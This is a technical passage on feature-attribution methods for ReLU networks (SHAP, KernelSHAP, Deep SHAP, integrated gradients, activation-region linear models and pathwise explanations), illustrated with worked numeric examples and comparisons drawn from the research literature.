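SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes its formula from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are features, and the payoff is the network's output. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. For n features, the score of feature i is:

φi = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that don't contain i

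The term in brackets is the change from adding feature i to the set S. The fraction in front of it is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The score is therefore the average change from adding feature i, across all orderings of the features.

For the small network, the four outputs in the previous table are all the calculation needs:

| Order of adding | Change from x1 | Change from x2 |
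|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 | 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 |
| x2, then x1 | 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 | 1.0 − 0 = 1.0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The averages add up to 1.5 because the changes in each row do.

Averaging matters most when features interact strongly. Lundberg and Lee use a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. For a patient with both, removing one symptom raises the score from 2 to 5, which suggests that each contributes −3. The Shapley value averages this −3 with the +5 that a symptom adds when the patient has no other. Each symptom therefore gets 1, and the two values add up to the score of 2. In a test with 30 people, the most common way of assigning credit agreed with SHAP better than with LIME, which is evidence that SHAP's scores are intuitive but not that they are faithful.

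Lundberg and Lee justify the formula by three properties:

- *Local accuracy*: the scores plus a constant φ0, the output with no features present, add up to the network's output.
- *Missingness*: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that adding a feature makes at least as much difference as before, whichever other features are present, its score doesn't fall.

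According to Lundberg and Lee's theorem, the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with all three properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Their method adds the features in one fixed order and scores each by the change it causes. On the small network, always adding x1 first gives scores of 0.3 and 1.2, and this method satisfies all three properties. To rule it out, the theorem also needs symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee had considered redundant. Symmetry requires equal scores for features that play the same role.

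Even with symmetry, the theorem applies only once v is fixed. Sarpong and Commey note that the theorem does not determine v, and that the choice can matter a lot.

### What replaces an absent feature

A network needs a value for every input, so v(S) must specify what happens to the features outside S. The literature has three main answers:

- *Baseline*: set them to the values in one reference input x′.
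- *Marginal expectation*: replace them with values from other examples, regardless of the features in S, and average the outputs.
- *Conditional expectation*: average the outputs over only those examples that agree with the input on the features in S.

The marginal and conditional versions coincide when the features are statistically independent, but otherwise they can differ greatly. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the function f(x, y) = y², which ignores x. In their data, nearly all examples are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, and a very rare one is (5, 5). The average output is about 2.5 and the output at (5, 5) is 25, so the two features share a difference of 22.5. With conditional expectations, x = 5 implies y = 5 and vice versa, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 11.25. With marginal expectations, x gets zero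 and y gets 22.5.

The same thing happened when Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional version gave non-zero scores to the other seven, while the baseline version gave them zero. If the data is so sparse that no other example shares any of the input's values, each feature alone identifies the example, so the conditional version gives all features the same score whatever the model computes.

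The marginal version also has a weakness, because it scores the example above by evaluating f at points such as (5, 1), a combination that never occurs. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this concern about mixing an input with a baseline: a network may behave oddly on combinations unlike its training data, and the scores then include this behaviour. But if the aim is to explain what the network computes, the conditional version seems to make the worse error, because its scores partly reflect the data and can give credit to a feature the network ignores.

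Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but calculated it using simplifying assumptions. If the features are independent, the conditional version equals the marginal one. If the model is also linear, the average input can serve as a single baseline. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that KernelSHAP, the best-known general method, typically computes the marginal version, which they call interventional. Published "SHAP values" therefore often differ from those the original definition would give.

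### The cost of exact Shapley values

Computing the scores by enumeration requires v(S) for all 2^n sets of features, which means four sets for the small network, about a million for 20 features, and about 10^236 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The marginal version also requires running the network on many background examples for each set.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem in general. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) explains why for classifiers that answer yes or no (1 or 0) about a list of yes-or-no features. If every list is equally likely, local accuracy makes the scores add up to the classifier's answer minus its average answer over all lists. That average is the number of lists with the answer "yes" divided by 2^n, so any method for computing the scores could also be used to count those lists. Counting them is #P-hard, which makes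 it at least as hard as any problem in NP. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that computing the scores is also #P-hard for logistic regression and networks with sigmoid activation functions, even when the features are independent.

Marzouk and colleagues show that the choice of v also affects how hard the scores are to compute. For decision trees and linear regression, baseline and marginal scores can be computed in polynomial time, but conditional scores are NP-hard to compute when the distribution comes from a dataset. For neural networks, including those with ReLU, the scores are hard to compute even with a single baseline.

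These results concern the worst case, and particular networks may be easier. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes exact scores with techniques from formal verification. Its algorithm groups feature sets by whether they include or exclude certain features. For each group, it calculates lower and upper bounds on how much adding a feature to any set in the group changes the network's output, and it splits the group if the bounds are too far apart. If the change is a linear function throughout a group, the two bounds meet and the group needs no more splitting. For a ReLU network, this can happen early in the splitting because the network is made of linear pieces.

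On networks trained on tabular data, ordinary enumeration was faster than the new method for up to 2^20 feature sets but ran out of memory beyond that. The new method found exact scores for up to 2^25 sets, with a median time of 316 seconds at that size. For a dataset with 60 features, it couldn't find exact scores but took 13 seconds to bound each score to within 10% of the network's output. It failed to find tight bounds on three other datasets with fewer than 60 features.

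On an MNIST network with the pixels grouped into 64 patches and zero as the baseline, the algorithm found the exact scores in 34 seconds. There are more than 10^19 sets of patches, but the network's output was the same for many of them, which made the computation faster. This doesn't give a score for each pixel, and an image network with fewer repeated outputs could take far longer.

### KernelSHAP and Deep SHAP

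Most users estimate Shapley values instead. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper as SHAP, does so by changing LIME's regression. It drops the complexity penalty and replaces the distance kernel with this one, where M is the number of features and k the number present in the sample:

π = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. A sample's weight is infinite when it has no features or all features present, so the linear model must fit those two outputs exactly. For the small network, this fixes the constant at 0 and requires the two coefficients to add up to 1.5. The other two samples have equal weight, with outputs of 0.3 (x1 only) and 1.0 (x2 only). These outputs add up to 1.3, which is 0.2 short of the required 1.5, so the best fit raises each by 0.1. The resulting coefficients, 0.4 and 1.1, are the exact Shapley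 values.

KernelSHAP is less local than its origin in LIME suggests, because its kernel doesn't favour samples near the input. With 15 features, it gives a set of one feature the same weight as a set of 14, and about 1,700 times the weight of a set of seven. LIME's distance kernel would give almost no weight to a sample with only one feature left, because that sample is far from the input.

A regression over all 2^M samples would take as much computation as enumeration, so for larger problems KernelSHAP uses a random subset, and its scores are estimates. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, it needed fewer runs of the model than an older sampling method to reach similar accuracy. Boetius and colleagues point out that a single run of such an estimator is much faster than their exact method but doesn't indicate how large its error is.

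Deep SHAP is a faster approximation for neural networks. It calculates Shapley values for each small component, such as one weighted sum or one ReLU, and combines them backwards through the layers. For a ReLU, it uses the change in the neuron's output from the baseline, divided by the change in its input, as a slope. On the small network, neuron A's sum and output both rise from 0 to 3, so its ratio is 1. Neuron B's sum falls from 0 to −1 but its output stays at 0, so its ratio is 0. C and D have ratios of 1 and 0. Multiplying along the connections gives slopes of 0.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2, so the scores are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and −0.5 × (−2) = 1.0.

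These scores add up to 1.5, but they aren't the network's Shapley values, which are 0.4 and 1.1. The method is fast because it never evaluates the network at (1, 0), where B is on.

Sundararajan and Najmi also object that Deep SHAP's scores depend on how the network is built, because the method works layer by layer. For the product x1 × x2 × x3, with all three features at 1 and a baseline of 0, Deep SHAP gives scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies x1 by x2 first, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies x2 by x3 first. The function is the same in both cases, and its Shapley values are 1/3 each.

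### Integrated gradients: adding up slopes along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms to choose integrated gradients because they found that experiments could not separate errors in an attribution method from odd behaviour in the network. For example, deleting high-scoring pixels may lower the network's output only because the damaged image looks unlike the training data.

Integrated gradients start from the gradient, which lists the slope of the output with respect to each feature. Multiplying each slope by the feature's value is a common way to explain linear models, but it can fail badly for a network. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though moving x from a baseline of 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

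Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The score of feature i is:

IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα, with α going from 0 to 1

Here ∂F/∂xi is the slope with respect to feature i, and α marks the position on the line. For f, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

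On the small network, the line from (0, 0) to (1, −2) consists of the points (α, −2α). Neuron A receives 3α and neuron B receives −α, so A is on and B is off everywhere except at the starting point. The slopes are therefore constant at 0.5 and −0.5, and the scores are 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and −2 × (−0.5) = 1.0. In most networks, the slopes change many times along the line, so their average is less obvious.

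The main axioms are:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. This follows from completeness. A second part of the axiom gives a score of zero to any feature that the function doesn't depend on.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, however different their hidden neurons are.

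Exact Shapley values with a single baseline satisfy all three. Deep SHAP violates implementation invariance, as the product of three features shows. LIME satisfies it in principle because it uses only the model's outputs, but Sundararajan and colleagues object that LIME doesn't guarantee sensitivity. If all its samples fell on the flat part of f, LIME would give x a weight of zero.

Completeness lets users read the scores as shares of the output. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction for one molecule, and all other pairs for −3%. Several atoms in one molecule also had identical scores despite having different neighbours. This led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design, which treated all atoms of the same type and with the same kinds of bonds identically.

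The 2017 paper also argues that integrated gradients is the natural choice among "path methods", which add up slopes along a path from the baseline to the input. It is the only single-path method that treats symmetric features equally. However, averaging over several paths, as baseline Shapley does, also satisfies the axioms. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report counterexamples to the 2017 paper's claim that only path methods satisfy a certain list of axioms. They offer four other sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods.

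Software approximates the integral with a sum of gradients at m equally spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. If the scores don't add up to F(x) − F(x′), as completeness requires, the user should increase m. For f above, 20 steps give 0.9 and 300 give about 0.993, if the slope at the corner x = 1 counts as zero.

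Integrated gradients takes little computation compared with Shapley values. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, adding the pixels one at a time in a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, and a good estimate of the Shapley values needs many orders. However, integrated gradients requires access to the model's gradients, so it doesn't work on decision trees, whose output changes in jumps.

### When baseline Shapley and integrated gradients agree

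With the same baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the same total, F(x) − F(x′), among the features. Shapley values switch each feature from its baseline value to its actual value in one step and average the resulting changes in output over all orders, while integrated gradients moves all features together. Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two by cutting each feature's change into many small steps and treating every step as a separate player. As the steps shrink, the Shapley values of a smooth function approach the integrated gradients.

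*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), a study from the bank Wells Fargo, identifies when the two methods give the same scores. They agree on additive functions, in which each feature has its own separate effect, provided those effects are differentiable. They also agree on products such as x1 × x2 × x3, and on sums of such products and additive terms. These functions include many traditional statistical models.

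More complicated interactions separate them. These examples all use a baseline of zero:

| Function | Input (x1, x2) | Baseline Shapley | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 × x2² | (1, 1) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.33 and 0.67 |
| (x1 + x2)³ | (5, 1) | 170 and 46 | 180 and 36 |
| min(x1, x2) | (1, 3) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| max(x1, x2) | (3, 1) | 2.5 and 0.5 | 3 and 0 |

For the cube, integrated gradients divides the total 5 to 1, the same ratio as the inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi call this proportionality and find the result a bit more principled. For the minimum, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller feature, which limits the output, while Shapley values split the credit equally because neither feature could have raised the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

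The maximum matters most for ReLU networks, which can compute it with three hidden neurons, since max(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2), where the last two terms sum to x2. The small network contains interactions of this kind, so its Shapley values (0.4 and 1.1) differ from its integrated gradients (0.5 and 1.0).

Feng and colleagues also measured how much the scores differ on trained networks. They generated 10,000 examples from an additive function of five features, trained ReLU networks on them and compared the scores at 100 points. The two methods agree on the original function but differ slightly on the networks, which only approximate it. For a second function, with eight features and several interactions, the gap between the methods was not much larger on the networks than on the function.

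The researchers conclude that users can choose a method for convenience, and recommend baseline Shapley because it also works for tree models. That advice suits tables with a handful of columns. For a ReLU network, support for tree models doesn't matter, and if the input has thousands of pixels, the amount of computation Shapley values require is a strong reason to prefer integrated gradients.

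## How do the scores relate to the activation pattern?

In a ReLU network, the full activation pattern determines how steeply the output changes with each feature. Gradients and integrated gradients therefore follow from the network's weights and the activation patterns it passes through, as do LIME and SHAP scores in some cases.

### Why each pattern gives a linear function

ReLU is the only non-linear step in the network. Once we fix whether each ReLU passes its sum on or outputs zero, the network's output is a linear function of its input, plus a constant that comes from the biases.

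The weights into a layer form a matrix with one row per neuron. Switching a neuron off has the same effect as replacing its row and its bias with zeros. For a network with two hidden layers, let W1, W2 and W3 be the weight matrices and b1, b2 and b3 the biases. Let D1 and D2 be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each on neuron in the layer and a 0 for each off neuron. Then:

- first hidden layer: h1 = D1(W1x + b1)
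- second hidden layer: h2 = D2(W2h1 + b2)
- output: y = W3h2 + b3

Substituting each line into the next gives y = Wx + b, where:

- W = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1
- b = W3 D2 W2 D1 b1 + W3 D2 b2 + b3

A deeper network just adds more factors. W and b depend on the input only through D1 and D2, so all inputs with the same pattern share them. Those inputs form a linear region, and Wx + b is its local linear model. If a classifier ends in a softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities, the scores are linear within the region but the probabilities are not.

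In the small network from the earlier sections, neuron A has the row (1, −1) and neuron B has (1, 1). At the input (1, −2), B is off, so its row becomes (0, 0). Neuron C combines the two rows with weights 0.5 and −0.2, which gives 0.5 × (1, −1) − 0.2 × (0, 0) = (0.5, −0.5). D is off, so y1 has the same weights as C. At (1, 0), B is on and keeps its row, so the weights become 0.5 × (1, −1) − 0.2 × (1, 1) = (0.3, −0.7).

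*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) describes another way to get these weights, which is to multiply the weights along each path from input to output whose neurons are all on. At (1, 0), x1 reaches y1 through A and C with weight 0.5 and through B and C with weight −0.2, for a total of 0.3.

The small network has six linear regions:

| Neurons that are on | y1 in the region | Example input |
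|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 | (1, −2) |
| A, B, C | 0.3x1 − 0.7x2 | (1, 0) |
| A, B | 0 | (2, 1) |
| A, B, D | 0.4x1 − 0.6x2 | (4, 3) |
| B, D | −0.1x1 − 0.1x2 | (0, 1) |
| none | 0 | (−1, 0) |

The weights don't always identify the pattern, since two of the six patterns give y1 = 0. An activation rule that fixes only some neurons may cover several local linear models. The rule "C on" guarantees class 1, but it covers the first two rows of the table, so the weight of x1 could be 0.5 or 0.3. The rule "A on, B off" covers only the first row, because it determines the states of C and D.

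### OpenBox and unwrapping

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) turns this algebra into a method called OpenBox. It runs each training input through the network and records the pattern. If the pattern is new, OpenBox multiplies out the matrices and stores the local linear model and the boundaries of its region. It only processes patterns that occur, so the number of possible patterns doesn't matter. It also handles other activation functions made of straight pieces, by recording which piece each neuron uses.

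An OpenBox explanation has two parts. The weights in W, which Chu and colleagues call decision features, describe how the class scores change within the region. The polytope boundary features explain why the input belongs to that region. They are the weights in the inequalities that bound it. In a ReLU network, each neuron has one inequality, which requires the neuron's sum to be above zero if the neuron is on and at most zero if it is off.

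At (1, −2), the inequalities for C and D follow from the one for A, so OpenBox removes them as redundant. This leaves "A on, B off", the same rule that Gopinath and colleagues' solver-based search finds for this input. The two procedures generally give different results, because OpenBox removes an inequality only if the region stays the same. The solver-based search removes any condition that isn't needed for the predicted class, so its rule may cover many regions.

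*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* derives the same local linear models using the D matrices above, and calls the procedure unwrapping. It also scores each feature's importance over a whole dataset by averaging the square of the feature's weight across regions, counting each region in proportion to its number of training inputs. It then scales the scores so that those for all the features and the constant add up to 1.

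### How many inputs share a region

A local linear model is most useful as a summary when many inputs share it. Chu and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden neurons to tell coats from pullovers in small greyscale images. They used a constraint that pushed its weights to be non-negative and mostly zero. The network had 1,024 possible patterns but used only 18, and one region contained over 98% of the training images, so the network applied the same linear classifier to nearly all of them.

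Larger networks can have almost one local linear model per record. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* reports that a network with four layers of 40 neurons, trained on about 7,900 credit records, had 7,423 local linear models, and that 98.2% of its regions contained records of only one class. According to the paper, the models for such small regions are unreliable and the regions themselves are a sign of overfitting. The weights still describe exactly what the network computes in those regions, but they are unreliable evidence of how the features relate to credit risk.

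As a remedy, the paper merges small regions with larger neighbours and combines regions with similar weights. Cheng and colleagues also group regions, into a few "regimes" on which the network is approximately linear. The simplified models are easier to read, but they are surrogates and can differ from the network.

Sometimes there are few enough groups to read without merging them. Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, grouped inputs that turned on exactly the same neurons and used the weights of each group's local linear model as feature importance. They tested this on an artificial task with ten yes-or-no features. The correct answer was v1 if v3 was "yes" and v2 otherwise, and the other seven features were irrelevant.

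A network with six hidden neurons learned the task perfectly and divided the inputs into three groups. One group contained every input with the answer "no", and the other two split the "yes" inputs by the value of v3. In the group where v3 was "yes", v1 had a positive weight and v2 had a weight of zero. In the group where v3 was "no", v2 had a positive weight and v1 had a weight of zero. When trained without the original penalty on large activations, the network still solved the task but used eight groups, one for each combination of v1, v2 and v3. The number of groups therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on the task.

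The weights are only half of the explanation, because the region's boundaries, rather than W, describe what separates its inputs from the rest. In the example, every input in the group with a positive weight for v1 has v1 = "yes", so v1 never varies within the group. If v1 changed to "no", the answer would change and the input would move to another group.

Picchiotti and Gori also applied the method to records of Titanic passengers, where a network of the same size was 77% accurate and again formed three groups. One group consisted of women in first class, about 16% of the passengers, and the network predicted that all of them survived. Greater age raised the survival score in this group and lowered it in the other two, a difference that a single weight for age would have hidden. They warn that when features are strongly correlated or very numerous, the weights can't simply be read as importance.

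### Gradients and the missing constant

Within a linear region, the slope of the output with respect to each feature is that feature's weight, so the plain gradient equals W. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives each feature a score of wi × xi. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* that these scores are the terms of Wx in the unwrapped model. The scores leave out the constant b.

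The omission makes no difference in the small network, which has no biases. At (1, −2), the scores are 0.5 and 1.0, and they add up to the output of 1.5. But the constant can be larger than everything else, as in an example network that Lim and colleagues use. With its neurons renamed P, Q and R, it is:

- P = ReLU(−x1 + x2)
- Q = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 4)
- R = ReLU(P − Q + 2)
- y = R − 1

The network predicts the positive class when y is above zero. At (1, 4), P is 3, Q is 1, R is 4 and y is 3. All three neurons are on, so the local linear model is y = −2x1 + 5. Gradient times input gives a score of −2 for x1 and 0 for x2. Neither score is positive, although the output is, because the method does not assign the constant 5 to either feature.

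If the baseline x′ is in the same region as the input x, the constant cancels and the difference between the two outputs is W(x − x′). The scores then sum to this difference, but they depend on the choice of baseline.

In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) convert a network into an equivalent decision tree and call the importance scores they derive from its weights "ground truth", though they acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings. The weights and the constant are ground truth about how the output varies within a region, but whether −2 is the right score for x1 when the output is 3 depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

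### Integrated gradients across several regions

In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each region, so the integral in integrated gradients becomes a sum with one term for each region on the line from the baseline to the input. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, calculate each term by multiplying the region's weight for a feature by the feature's change within that region. The sum equals the feature's total change multiplied by its average weight along the line, where each region counts in proportion to its share of the line.

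In the small network, for example, neuron B's sum falls from 2 to −1 along the straight line from the baseline (2, 0) to the input (1, −2). B changes state where its sum reaches zero, two thirds of the way along, at about (1.33, −1.33). No other neuron changes state.

| Part of the line | Share | Weight of x1 | Weight of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) to (1.33, −1.33), B on | 2/3 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| (1.33, −1.33) to (1, −2), B off | 1/3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
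| Weighted average | | 0.367 | −0.633 |

Between the baseline and the input, x1 changes by −1 and x2 by −2, so their scores are about −0.367 and 1.267. These add up to 0.9, the difference between the output at the input (1.5) and at the baseline (0.6). Using only the weights at the input would give −0.5 and 1.0, which add up to 0.5, almost half of the difference too low. Integrated gradients gets the total right because it also includes a region that doesn't contain the input, and here that region has twice as much influence as the input's own.

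If the input and the baseline have the same pattern, the line between them lies in one region, because regions are convex, so integrated gradients equals W(x − x′). In a network without biases, this always happens with a baseline of zero. Scaling the input by a positive number scales every neuron's sum by the same number, so no neuron changes state along the line. This is why integrated gradients and gradient times input both give 0.5 and 1.0 for the small network when the baseline is (0, 0).

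Sotoudeh and Thakur find the crossing points layer by layer. In the first layer, each neuron's sum changes at a constant rate along the line, so its values at the two ends determine where it reaches zero. The crossings cut the line into pieces. Each piece is still straight after passing through the layer, so the same procedure works on the next one. Their program often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

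Sotoudeh and Thakur used the exact scores to measure the error of the usual method, which samples gradients at equally spaced points. On three networks that classify small photos, the sampled scores were off by 25% to 45% on average, even with enough samples for the scores to add up to approximately the right total, which is the check that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. A correct total is weak evidence that the individual scores are right, because errors in different features can cancel. They got better accuracy from fewer samples with the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step.

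Exact Shapley values depend on the regions containing mixtures of the input and the baseline, because they use the network's outputs at those points, which usually don't lie on the line between the two. For the same example, the mixtures are (1, 0), with an output of 0.3, and (2, −2), with an output of 2.0. Averaging over the two orders of switching the features from baseline to input gives scores of −0.4 and 1.3, which are close to the integrated gradients scores but not equal to them. Integrated gradients reduces to W(x − x′) if the input and the baseline share a region. Shapley values do too if all the mixtures are also in that region.

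### When LIME recovers the local weights

A LIME-style regression recovers W if all the samples lie in the input's region, the regression has no penalty, and its features are the raw input values. The last two conditions often fail by design, because LIME may limit the number of non-zero weights and usually uses superpixels or bins as features.

Whether the samples stay in one region depends on how far they spread. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) gives a formula for the distance to the nearest boundary. The distance to each neuron's boundary is the absolute value of the neuron's sum divided by the length of the sum's gradient, and the smallest of these is the distance to the nearest boundary. At (1, −2), neuron B has a sum of −1 and a gradient of (1, 1), whose length is √2, so its distance is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The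 distances for the other three neurons are each about 2.12.

Samples within 0.71 of the input are therefore guaranteed to have its pattern, while a wider sample may mix regions. Suppose LIME uses four samples, made by moving one feature at a time up or down by the same amount. If the amount is 0.5, the fitted weights are 0.5 and −0.5, exactly W. If it is 2, two of the samples have B on:

| Sample | State of B | y1 |
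|---|---|---|
| (3, −2) | on | 2.3 |
| (−1, −2) | off | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | on | 0.3 |
| (1, −4) | off | 2.5 |

The fitted weights are (2.3 − 0.5)/4 = 0.45 for x1 and (0.3 − 2.5)/4 = −0.55 for x2, and neither region has these weights.

Chu and colleagues criticize LIME for this lack of exactness, but a user may want scores that mix several regions. Khakzar and colleagues note that a network's gradient can change drastically around an input, and that LIME captures the general direction of change by fitting a whole neighbourhood. If the region is tiny, W is exact only for changes too small to be of interest, and LIME's wider fit may be a better guide to realistic changes.

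### Explanations from part of the pattern

The local linear model adds the effects of all the neurons that are on, including effects that cancel. In Lim and colleagues' example, x2 has a weight of zero at (1, 4) because raising it by 1 raises both P and Q by 1, and R depends on P − Q. They argue that the full pattern sends "mixed messages" because it combines reasons for the positive class with reasons against it.

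Their pathwise method uses only a connected subset of the on neurons. Since W is the sum of the weight products along all active paths, leaving out some neurons simply removes some terms from the sum. The method chooses neurons from the last hidden layer backwards:

1. Multiply each neuron's value by its weight for each class, to get its contribution to each class score.
2. Use a softmax to turn these contributions into shares that add up to 1 over the classes.
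3. Keep the neurons with the largest shares for the class being explained, up to a chosen number. A neuron's share must also exceed one divided by the number of classes.
4. Repeat this for the previous layer, counting only effects that pass through the neurons already kept.

The user decides how many layers the path includes. If the path stops before the first hidden layer, the method uses the full local linear model for the layers below it. Different paths can explain different parts of an image. For a photo of a fox, Lim and colleagues show one path that highlights the eyes and another that highlights an ear.

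At the input (1, 4), when the method keeps one neuron per layer, it keeps R and P and drops Q. The remaining path has weights of −1 for x1 and 1 for x2. Multiplying these by the input gives scores of −1 and 4, so x2 becomes the main reason for the positive class, although its score in the full model was zero.

The path no longer reproduces the network's output. It computes −x1 + x2 + 1, which is 4 at this input, while the network's output is 3. The two scores do add up to 3, but only because they omit the path's constant of 1. Raising x2 to 5 would raise the path's output to 5 but leave the network's unchanged. The path correctly shows that x2 supports the positive class through P, but the score for x2 doesn't measure how changing x2 would affect the network's output.

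The formula for the path through Q and R, −x1 − x2 + 5, gives exactly 0 for the input, which puts it on the boundary between the classes, not in the negative class as Lim and colleagues say. Q does lower the output, though, so the point about opposing effects stands.

Khakzar and colleagues also select a subset of neurons, which they call a critical pathway, but they keep the output unchanged by freezing all other neurons at their current values. They measure a neuron's contribution either by multiplying its value by the gradient of the output with respect to that neuron and taking the absolute value, or by applying integrated gradients to the neurons with a baseline of zero. They consider a zero baseline easier to justify for neurons than for pixels, because a neuron at zero has not detected its feature, while a black pixel may be part of the object.

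By the first measure, the contributions at (1, 4) are 4 for R, 3 for P and 1 for Q. If the pathway keeps R and P, Q becomes a constant of 1, and the output is (P − 1 + 2) − 1 = −x1 + x2. The attribution, which Khakzar and colleagues call the pathway gradient, is the gradient of this simplified network. It has the same weights as Lim and colleagues' path but a different constant:

| Model | Linear function | At (1, 4) | At (1, 5) |
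|---|---|---|---|
| Full local linear model | −2x1 + 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Path through P and R | −x1 + x2 + 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Critical pathway, Q frozen | −x1 + x2 | 3 | 4 |

Freezing Q corrects the output at the input itself, but not the effect of changing x2. Only the full model matches the network at both points.

Freezing also avoids a problem with pruning, which looks for a small set of neurons that gives the same output when all others are set to zero. Setting a neuron to zero changes the sums in later layers and can switch on neurons that were off, so the selected neurons may reproduce the output through a calculation that the original network never performed. Khakzar and colleagues showed this with a pruning algorithm designed to find misleading solutions. When it kept 10% of the neurons in VGG16, about 69% of those had been off for the original image. For an existing pruning-based method, the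 figure was about 8% even with its best starting values.

A critical pathway that keeps only neurons with non-zero contributions excludes off neurons, because an off neuron contributes zero by either measure. Khakzar and colleagues prove that the simplified network is then linear in some neighbourhood of the input. The pathway can still include both neurons that raise the output and neurons that lower it, because the first measure ranks neurons by the size of their contribution, regardless of sign. Lim and colleagues' method, by contrast, selects only neurons that favour the class being explained.

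## Do a rule and a set of scores answer the same question?

A rule and a set of scores give different information. An activation rule states conditions that are enough for an output, while a score measures how much one feature contributed to the output compared with a baseline. A feature can therefore have a large score even though the network would choose the same class without it.

### What is enough and what contributes

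In the small network with neurons A to D, suppose x2 is fixed at −2 and x1 ranges from −1 to 2. Neuron A receives x1 + 2, which is at least 1, so A is on. Neuron B receives x1 − 2, which is at most 0, so B is off. The rule "A on, B off" therefore holds and the class is 1 throughout this range. Yet at the input (1, −2), SHAP gives x1 a score of 0.4 and integrated gradients gives it 0.5, out of a total of 1.5.

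Both statements are true, partly because they concern different outputs. The rule is about the class, which depends only on whether y1 is positive, while the scores divide up the value of y1. With x2 at −2, y1 equals 0.5x1 + 1, so it rises from 0.5 to 2 as x1 goes from −1 to 2. This increases the margin for class 1 but never changes the class.

The statements also rest on different comparisons, because the rule keeps x2 at −2 while SHAP also counts the effect of x1 when x2 is at its baseline of 0. This matters even if SHAP is applied to the class, with an output of 1 for class 1 and 0 otherwise. At the baseline (0, 0) the classes tie, and changing either feature alone gives class 1. Whichever feature changes first gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives each a score of 0.5. The score for x1 therefore depends on the output at (1, 0), which has no bearing on what happens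 when x2 is −2.

Someone whose loan application was rejected may want to know whether a higher income would have changed the decision. A proof that the other features are enough for a rejection shows that it wouldn't have, which a score for income can't show. An analyst who wants to know why an applicant's risk estimate is well above average needs the scores, because a rule for "rejected" doesn't divide the difference among the features.

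### Minimal assignments

The example above turned a rule about neurons into a statement about one input feature. Gopinath and colleagues describe a general procedure for this, which they call finding a minimal assignment. It starts from an input that satisfies a rule σ and looks for a small set of feature values that is enough to satisfy σ:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Free one feature and ask a solver whether the remaining values still imply σ.
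3. If they do, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Continue until no other feature can be freed.

The fixed values guarantee the network's output, because they imply σ and σ implies the output. For the input (1, −2), with x1 between −1 and 2, the procedure frees x1 and keeps x2 = −2. Like the search for a minimal rule, the procedure is greedy, so trying the features in another order might leave fewer of them fixed.

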